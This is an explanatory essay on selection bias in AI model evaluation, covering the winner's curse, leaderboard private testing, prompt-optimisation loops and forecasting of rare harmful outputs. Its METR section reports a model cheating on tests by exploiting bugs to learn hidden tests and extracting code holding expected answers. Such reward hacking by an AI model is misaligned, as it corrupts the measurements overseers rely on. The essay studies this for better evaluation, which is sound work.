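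A holdout set removes only the bias that comes from luck. If a detector chose all the outputs, both halves share the detector's bias. Requiring a minimum difference, such as JANUS's ten points, also brings back a little selection bias, because a true difference near ten points passes mainly when luck has pushed the measured difference up. Auditors can avoid this by reporting the holdout result for every pattern they took forward, including those that failed.

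Splitting the outputs into a discovery set and a holdout set reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real pattern. Suppose that half of 160 outputs have some property, and that 60% of those fail, compared with 40% of the rest. A test of this one property at the 5% level would detect the difference about 73% of the time with all 160 outputs, but only 45% with a holdout set of 80. The overall chance with a split is even lower, because the pattern must first stand out in the discovery set. Testing ten properties on all 160 outputs, with a correction for the ten tests, would detect the difference about 41% of the time. An auditor with a short, complete list of properties may therefore do better without a split.

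It is hard to know how large each part should be because, as *How to make causal inferences using texts* points out, the analyst has to choose before knowing what there is to discover. *A novel framework for increasing research transparency* follows simulations by Anderson and Magruder that favour 35% for exploration and 65% for confirmation.

The result can also depend on how the outputs are split. Repantis and colleagues repeated their linked-table analysis with 200 random splits. The long-chain pattern passed in all 200, but another of the six patterns passed in only 132. Trying several splits and reporting the best one would be a new form of selection. So would revising a pattern after seeing the holdout errors and retesting it on the same outputs, because those outputs are then part of the discovery set.

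## Developers report the best result of many trials

Before releasing a model, a developer has usually tried many versions of it, with different training data, settings or prompts, and scored them on the same test. If the developer publishes the best of these scores, it will on average overstate that version's performance, even if every test was run properly, because the top-scoring version was probably lucky as well as good. Measuring that version again on fresh data and publishing the new score removes this bias, which is called the winner's curse.

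### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose $K$ candidates have the same true score, and each measured score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The best measured score then exceeds the true score by $s\,\kappa_K$ on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws.

A simple upper bound doesn't require a table of maxima. For any $\lambda > 0$,

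$$e^{\lambda E[\max \varepsilon_k]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{\lambda \max \varepsilon_k}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} E\big[e^{\lambda \varepsilon_k}\big] \;=\; K e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $E[\max \varepsilon_k] \le \ln K/\lambda + \lambda s^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2 \ln K}$. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, so the bound also covers candidates that answer the same questions.

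Suppose 20 candidates take a 500-question test, and each would get 60% right in the long run. The standard deviation of one score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points, and $\kappa_{20}$ is 1.87, so the best of the 20 scores is about 64.1% on average, 4.1 points too high. (The bound is 5.4 points.) The usual 95% interval around a single candidate's score lies entirely above the true accuracy 2.5% of the time, but the interval around the best of 20 independent scores does so about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.975^{20}$).

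A longer test reduces the excess, although it wouldn't help with a detector that favours failures. With 2,000 questions, the excess falls to about 2 points, because it comes from selecting on measurement error, which shrinks as the test gets longer. Adding candidates increases the excess slowly. With 400 candidates and 500 questions, it is 6.5 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated almost the same case, with 500 questions and candidates whose true score was about 59.6%. The best of 20 scored 3.7 points too high. This is a little below 4.1 because all the candidates answered the same questions, and an easy set raises every score together. With the simulation's mix of difficulties, the part of the error that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, which predicts an excess of 3.6.

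They also compared two equally good systems, A and B, where a developer tried three candidates for B and a varying number for A:

| Candidates tried for A | Excess in A's best score | How often A's best score beat B's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

When the two systems answered separate sets of questions, as they might if two companies ran their own tests, the system with the larger search won 71% of the time with 20 candidates against 5, and 88% of the time with 100 against 5. A reader who sees only the two best scores can't tell whether the higher one came from a better system or a larger search.

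### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from match results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could test several variants privately and choose which one to publish. In data collected from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Counting a separate leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs. The abstract of the paper's conference version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider".

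Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several variants and reporting the best score, using a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box reports about 100 points from testing only 10. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing fewer variants should gain less. Either gain would also reflect both luck and real quality, because the simulated variants differ in skill. A developer who tests 20 variants and releases the one that is truly best has a better model, and that part of the higher score is not an error.

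Their live experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of luck. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

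The average benefit of private testing can be estimated from the scores' margins of error, but not from one pair of copies. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The better of two equal variants would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by luck and probably reflects some real difference.

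Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, as the paper discloses. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper. In a first reply, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, they said they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objects that this misses the main point, because a developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release. According to The Decoder, the operators also dispute that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage.

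A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, accepts that selection bias exists but argues that it "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive. LMArena had been publishing scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. For developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it promised to label a score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 more votes after release.

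Votes collected after the developer chooses a variant reduce the selection bias, but if a score gives equal weight to 2,000 votes from before the choice and 2,000 from after it, half of the original bias remains. Only a score based entirely on the later votes would be free of it. The threshold for the label is also lenient, because a developer who tests exactly 10 variants avoids it, even though the expected bias with 10 equally good variants is already about three quarters of the bias with 27.

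Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three. In their reply, as it appears on their newer site, Arena, the operators instead promised an explicit policy allowing every developer to test several variants before release. This would make the competition fairer but would not make the winning scores more accurate. According to the leaderboard policy updated in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), the leaderboard includes only generally available models, and a public changelog records changes in method.

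Private testing also gives developers more prompts from Arena users to train on, because each variant collects its own. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. The model improved little on other tasks. Collecting new votes from the same kind of users wouldn't remove such a gain, because the model really has become better at pleasing them.

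### Measuring the procedure instead of the winner

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to report results after a search, which they call SIREN. It estimates how well a selection procedure performs on fresh data, instead of how well its winner happened to score. Their candidates are different prompts for the same model, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer searches for good prompts on one set of questions, then freezes a shortlist.
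2. The developer takes a separate pool of questions and splits it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each prompt gets a weight that increases with its score on the scoring half. The result for this split is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
4. The developer repeats the split, 10 times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

As with an auditor's holdout set, luck in the scoring half doesn't carry over to the held-out half. Repeating the split makes the result depend less on any one random division. In the simulations, using five splits instead of one narrowed the confidence intervals by 22%. Using ten narrowed them by only another 4%, because the splits reuse the same questions.

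The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly reweighting the data at random. Each question gets one random weight, applied wherever it appears, to account for its use in both choosing weights and measuring performance.

These intervals are guaranteed to be accurate only if the developer fixes the shortlist without using the evaluation pool and the pool is an independent sample of the questions that matter. Even then, the guarantee is only approximate for small pools, although in simulations with 100 to 2,000 questions the 95% intervals contained the target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. The guarantee covers the completed search and its shortlist, not what a new search might find.

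The most restrictive condition is that the weights must change smoothly with the scores. Always picking the top prompt violates this, because a tiny change in scores can move all the weight from one prompt to another. When Zhang and colleagues simulated two prompts of nearly equal quality, the intervals for this rule contained the target only 89.8% of the time.

With the smooth weights used in the main experiments, however, SIREN's result is close to a plain average of the shortlist, while most developers will want to use the best prompt. A prompt's weight is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt that gets 60% right receives only about 1.1 times the weight of one that gets 50% right.

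Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven models on maths and law questions, using two search methods. In their main results, the best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and method, while SIREN's result was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference is the value of SIREN's own weighted rule, so, as they acknowledge, part of the gap exists because the best prompt really is better than the average one.

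They also tested a method that estimates the luck better. It picks the best prompt on one part of the pool and scores it on the rest, over repeated splits. The best prompt's score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this method. Luck therefore explains at most about a quarter of the gap for maths prompts found by random search, but possibly nearly all of it for law prompts found by DSPy.

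In the simulation with two equally good systems, SIREN never selected a winner. The comparison with the ordinary method is uneven here too, because SIREN selects a winner only if the two 95% intervals don't overlap, while the ordinary method selects whichever system has the higher score. Overlapping intervals also don't show that two systems are equally good.

### Shrinking the winner's score

A developer who has no fresh data can still reduce the winner's curse by pulling each score towards the average of all the candidates. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe a common version of this, empirical Bayes shrinkage. If candidate $k$ has a measured score $y_k$ and the average over all candidates is $\bar y$, the corrected score is

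$$\hat v_k = \bar y + \alpha_k (y_k - \bar y), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_k^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and $s_k$ is that of the measurement error. This is the same fraction that determines how much of a detector's top score reflects real severity. The developer can estimate $\sigma^2$ by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured scores.

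If the true scores of the 20 candidates on the 500-question test instead vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, equal to the measurement error, the best measured score is 65.8% on average. Since $\alpha$ is one half, the corrected score is 62.9%, which is the winner's true score on average. If the candidates were all equally good, $\alpha$ would be zero and every corrected score would be 60%.

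Shrinkage can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose one prompt scores 70% on 50 questions and another scores 66% on 1,000, in a group whose true scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The corrected scores are 61.8% and 64.8%, so the prompt with the lower raw score is the better choice.

With few candidates, the estimate of $\sigma^2$ is poor, and a candidate that really is far better than the rest will get too low a score. Shrinkage also requires the losing candidates' scores, because a reader who knows only the winning score can't calculate $\bar y$ or $\sigma$.

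### Which error matters

Berman and colleagues study experiments in which a company tests several options and adopts the one with the best result. They separate three quantities that people often confuse. Suppose model X has a true score of 62 and model Y has a true score of 60, but X scores 61 on the test and Y scores 64. The developer therefore picks Y.

The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus its own true score, here $64 - 60 = 4$. The global winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus the true score of the best candidate, here $64 - 62 = 2$. Regret is the loss from choosing the wrong candidate, here $62 - 60 = 2$. The three always satisfy

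$$\text{selective curse} - \text{global curse} = \text{regret}.$$

The selective curse matters to people who will use the released model, because they get Y, whose true score is 60. The developer's choice of model depends only on regret. The global curse matters to someone who wants to know how good the best available candidate is.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, which mostly compared two options, no correction was best for every purpose. Uncorrected scores kept regret lowest because they use all the data to find the winner. Cross-fitting estimated the winner's value best unless the difference between the options was large. It picks the winner on one half of the data, measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When the difference was large, the uncorrected score gave the best estimate, because the better option nearly always won and luck had little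 effect on the choice.

A developer can use all the data to choose a model, but should usually not report the score that led to its selection. Correcting for selection bias tends to make estimates more variable, so a corrected estimate may be too noisy to show whether a new model beats the old one at all.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Some systems now repeatedly apply this kind of selection to themselves. A model proposes changes to its own instructions, tests each on a small set of tasks and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang (2026) tested such loops with Qwen models in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Each round produced four rewrites of the current instruction, and Hu and Tang used 600 separate items to measure the real effects.

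The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. When most changes are harmful, accepting any that score better inflates the results more than the ordinary winner's curse does. Suppose a change truly lowers accuracy by 8 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 points, which is realistic for a 16-item test. The change will still score better 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of about 4 points. The developer will then record an improvement even though the system has got worse.

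In a study with a plan fixed in advance, Hu and Tang ran loops on four combinations of model and task. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the separate items when the test had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. The larger test also led to better instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

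The overstatement wasn't limited to weak starting instructions or to the loops that Hu and Tang built. They restarted loops with the newer model Qwen3.5-4B from an instruction that was already good, and also examined GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. These are the average gains with 16 test items, in percentage points:

| Method and task | Gain on the items used for selection | Gain on separate items |
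|---|---|---|
| Loop from a good instruction, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from a good instruction, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Banking77 involves classifying requests from bank customers. Each row for loops averages only four runs, and each row for GEPA only five, so the small real gains and losses may well be zero. GEPA's published results use separate test sets, so the table doesn't show that those results are inflated.

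A natural remedy is to accept fewer changes. If the measurement errors are independent, the rule that maximises the expected improvement in one round accepts the best change only when its measured gain exceeds

$$-\mu\,\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposed change, $\sigma$ is the spread of true effects and $s$ is the measurement error. If the average change costs 5 points, with a spread of 5 and an error of 8, the threshold is 12.8 points. Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, adjusted for correlated errors, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ taken from earlier runs. They also tried a standard significance test, and a rule that picked a change on half of the items and required it to win on the other half too.

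None of these rules beat accepting whatever scored better. With 16 items, the rule based on earlier runs ended 2.1 points lower on average and the two-half rule 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Strict rules also reject real improvements, because a 16-item test can rarely confirm them.

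Another possible reason is that reusing the same items already makes a loop less likely to replace its current instruction. If luck on those items raises the current instruction's score by 8 points, a new instruction has to overcome that lead. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their results are consistent with it, but they didn't isolate its effect.

Shrinkage helps on average, but it can't remove an error that all the candidates share. A loop compares every proposed change with the same current instruction, so if that instruction scores low by chance, every change looks better than it is. Across whole runs with 16 items, shrinkage largely removed the average overstatement, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

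In a simpler check, Hu and Tang scored the loop's first and latest instructions on 64 items that it had never used, which took a tenth as much testing as the loop itself. This removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is about as large as many of the gains, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

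### Runs that the evaluator throws away

Discarding runs is also a form of selection, and it can change a result even when the evaluator doesn't prefer any particular outcome. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated. In some runs it exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

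| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task 100 times, solves it honestly 20 times, fails honestly 40 times and cheats successfully 40 times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% (20 out of 60) if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, the success rate used to define the time horizon.

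Each treatment measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model delivers a legitimate solution under the test conditions. The rate at which the model could solve the task without cheating is between 20% and 60%, depending on how many of the 40 cheating runs would otherwise have succeeded. Discarding those runs gives the right rate only if the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the others. If the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, the estimate will be too high.

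Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which helps explain the very wide interval. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours depend on METR detecting the cheating, since undetected cheating counts as a success in both. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

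### Average, best-of-k and all-of-k success

A developer who runs every task several times can summarise the results in different ways. The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The best-of-$k$ rate is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the all-of-$k$ rate is the share on which every attempt does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the three rates are

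$$p, \qquad 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad p^k.$$

If a system has a $p = 0.7$ chance of success on each of four independent attempts, its single-attempt success rate is 70%, its chance of succeeding at least once (best-of-$k$) is 99%, and its chance of succeeding every time (all-of-$k$) is 24%. All three figures accurately describe the same system. Users get the best-of-$k$ rate only if a perfect ranker picks the attempt they see. The all-of-$k$ rate is more relevant for an agent that must do the same job every day without supervision.

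A system's average success rate doesn't determine how often it solves a task at least once in four attempts (its best-of-4 rate) or on all four (its all-of-4 rate). One system might have a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but the first has a best-of-4 rate of 94% and an all-of-4 rate of 6%, while both rates are 50% for the second.

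A developer who has made $n$ attempts at a task, $c$ of them successful, can estimate both rates without bias by considering every way of choosing $k$ of the attempts:

$$\text{best-of-}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{all-of-}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts at a task, there are 210 ways to choose four of those attempts. Five of these sets contain no success and five contain only successes, so the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 97.6%, and the estimated chance that all four succeed is 2.4%. Averaging each estimate over all tasks gives the rates for the whole test.

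The best-of-$k$ rate also differs from the best score in $k$ complete runs of a benchmark. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of passing each of 500 tasks and the developer runs the whole test four times. The best of the four scores will average about 72%, which overstates the system's success rate by 2 points because of the winner's curse. Taking the best attempt on each task instead gives 99%. A reader who sees only "best of four" can't tell which of these the developer calculated.

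## Estimating the worst case from selected extremes

Reading the most extreme outputs is the right way to look for the worst failure, but the result depends on how many outputs the auditor searched. A release test may cover a thousand queries, while the released system answers a million. The auditor can't reliably estimate the worst of the million outputs from the worst of the thousand without working out how the severity of the worst failure grows with the number of outputs.

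### The size of the search

For a system that fails independently once in 100,000 outputs, the formula for at least one failure, $1-(1-p)^n$, gives:

| Outputs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A developer who tests 1,000 outputs of this system will find no failures 99% of the time, yet at least one failure in the first million outputs is almost certain. With 95% confidence, a test of 1,000 outputs with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%. A rate just below that would mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million outputs.

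The same conclusion follows without any assumption about how often outputs fail. If the tested and deployed outputs are random draws from the same traffic, each is equally likely to be the worst. With 1,000 outputs tested and a million deployed, the chance that the worst one is among those tested is about 0.1%.

The size of the search can also change which of two systems looks worse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When each model always chose its most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

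Mistakes by the automated judge could account for some of that increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests for a perfectly safe model. Its false-alarm rate is probably lower, because after the same number of samples it had flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. If the false-alarm rate is the same for every model and request, that rate can be at most about 2 in 100,000.

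### Three families of maxima

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with estimating worst cases. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of yearly maximum river levels. An auditor can similarly record the highest score in each of many equal-sized windows and use those scores to predict the highest score in a much larger window.

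This is possible because the maxima of large windows follow only a few patterns. If scores are independent and the windows are large enough, the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, can approach only three families. It approaches the Fréchet family when very high scores thin out slowly, like a power law. The Gumbel family arises when they thin out roughly exponentially or faster, as with normal scores, and the reverse Weibull family when scores approach a fixed upper limit in a regular way. One formula covers all three:

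$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the location of the distribution, $\sigma$ is its spread, and $\xi$ is its shape parameter. $\xi$ is positive for the Fréchet distribution and negative for the reverse Weibull, and the Gumbel distribution is the limit as $\xi$ approaches zero.

A window $k$ times larger consists of $k$ original windows, so its maximum is the largest of their $k$ maxima and has the distribution $G(x)^k$. This distribution belongs to the same family, with its location higher by $\sigma(k^\xi-1)/\xi$, or by $\sigma \ln k$ in the Gumbel case.

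Suppose an auditor has the maximum from each of 50 windows of 1,000 outputs. These maxima have a location of 6 and a spread of 1, and the auditor wants to predict the maximum of a million outputs ($k = 1{,}000$).

| Shape | Family | Predicted location for a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Reverse Weibull | 11.0 |
| 0 | Gumbel | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | Fréchet | 16.0 |

Fifty maxima are too few to distinguish these shapes reliably. Even if an auditor knew the family was Gumbel, the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.6.

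The theorem also describes a limit, and real windows may be far from it. If scores are standard normal, a Gumbel distribution matched to the mean and standard deviation of the maximum of 100 outputs can be extrapolated to windows of a million outputs. It predicts an average maximum of 5.6, but the true average is about 4.9.

Dependence between outputs can also make the fit count the same evidence more than once. A bug that lasts a week may produce seven similar daily maxima, which the fit will treat as independent. Changes in traffic are harder to correct for, because past maxima contain no information about a kind of request that users have only just begun to send. If the scores come from a detector, the fit predicts the highest score, which may not belong to the worst output.

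### A line through the ten highest scores

Keeping only the maximum from each window discards other high scores that carry information about the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses the ten highest scores from the whole test. It also replaces the pass-or-fail result for each output with a continuous measure, which shows how close the model came to failing even when the test produces no failures.

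That measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to a particular query shows the behaviour in question. A query that produces a failure once in 10,000 answers will almost always look safe when tested once, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%, not zero. The forecast takes four steps:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. The tester converts it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Probabilities can't exceed 1, but these scores have no upper limit, so a straight line can extend as far as needed.
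3. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high against the score, and fits a straight line by least squares.
4. The tester extends the line to the share $1/n$, which gives the score that about one query in $n$ should exceed, and converts this back to a probability.

The straight line is equivalent to the Gumbel assumption, because it implies that the share of scores above a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a model's training to its error, and by checking the forecasts.

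Suppose the fitted line for a test of 1,000 queries passes through a score of −2.0 for one query in 100 and −1.6 for one in 1,000.

| Share of queries | Score they exceed | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 10.8% |

The riskiest query in the test produces a failure less than 1% of the time. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest query is forecast to produce one about 11% of the time.

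A deployment can be risky even if its worst query is not, because small risks add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The method therefore also forecasts this combined risk by simulating deployments with the fitted tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests that a model should refuse. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas their method fits a line to the top ten.

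| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

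Larger tests reduced the line's average error much more than the baseline's. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the line's error fell from 2.15 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. The baseline's error stayed just above 2 because the baseline depends mainly on ordinary queries, which don't become more informative about the extremes in a larger test.

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so the main test measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. This measure leaves out equally harmful answers in different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in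 deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% in 75% of cases.

Forecasts can also help a tester with a fixed budget choose between using an expensive model to write a few good test queries and using a cheap one to write many weaker ones. Across 223 combinations of budget, cost and test size, the forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

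The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models from 2024, which are several generations old, so the error rates may not carry over to current systems. The experiments also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model. No deployment was more than about a thousand times larger than its test.

### Where the line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The queries were real user prompts from the WildChat dataset that its metadata marks as toxic, and the behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was 5 to 246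 times the forecast, with no clear trend with model size.

These factors are also selected extremes, because each comes from the worst of several deployment sizes. The test sets were also very small. The ten highest of 44 scores are nearly a quarter of the test, so a line through them describes much more than the extreme tail. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the top ten were 1% to 10% of the test.

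The forecasts were more often too high with larger tests. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000 on each of five measures, including reply length and text toxicity. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. For the measure based on offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so adding test data didn't steadily improve it.

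They trace the errors to three causes. One is that the ten highest scores depend partly on luck, which tends to push the forecast up when ranks are assigned in the usual way. This may be why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time. Another is that the tail may be curved, so a straight line forecasts too high or too low depending on the curve. For example, a score stops rising near its upper limit, while the line continues upwards.

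The most dangerous error occurs when a test happens to lack a rare kind of query. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a random test of 44 prompts contains no such attack about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one about 94% of the time. If the test contains no attacks, no fit to its ordinary prompts can show how the model handles them.

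A similar problem arises when traffic changes slightly after the test. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In their construction, high-risk queries make up only two in every $n$ queries on average. These queries barely affect the overall distribution, but a deployment of $n$ queries will probably contain at least one.

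They propose training the model so that its extremes follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts made the models reply mostly with asterisks, but a gentler version improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. Training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so they recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

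### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to estimate small failure probabilities by making failures happen more often, in a way that a calculation can undo. This is importance sampling. The tester samples outputs from a modified model $q$ that fails frequently, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original model $p$ to its probability under $q$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right],$$

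where $h(x)$ is 1 if output $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The modified model must have some chance of producing every failure that the original can produce.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the modified one fails once in five, with the same mix of failures. Each failure then has a weight of $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$. If 100 of 500 answers from the modified model fail, the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$, the original model's true failure rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

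Angell and colleagues make the modified model by activation steering, which changes its internal activations as it writes to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Strong steering produces more failures, but they may be unlike those of the original model, which makes the weights very uneven. To limit this, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a small part of the test queries.

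On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used 20 queries each to test two milder problems, agreeing with users to please them and inventing facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

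The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, because the reference estimates are noisy. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary answers contain no failure 37% of the time. The comparison left out requests where this happened, which is another form of selection. When a request with this true probability remains in the comparison, its reference estimate is on average 58% too high. For a true probability of 1 in 100,000, it is more than ten times too high. Disagreement about these rare failures may therefore come from errors in the reference estimates rather than in importance sampling.

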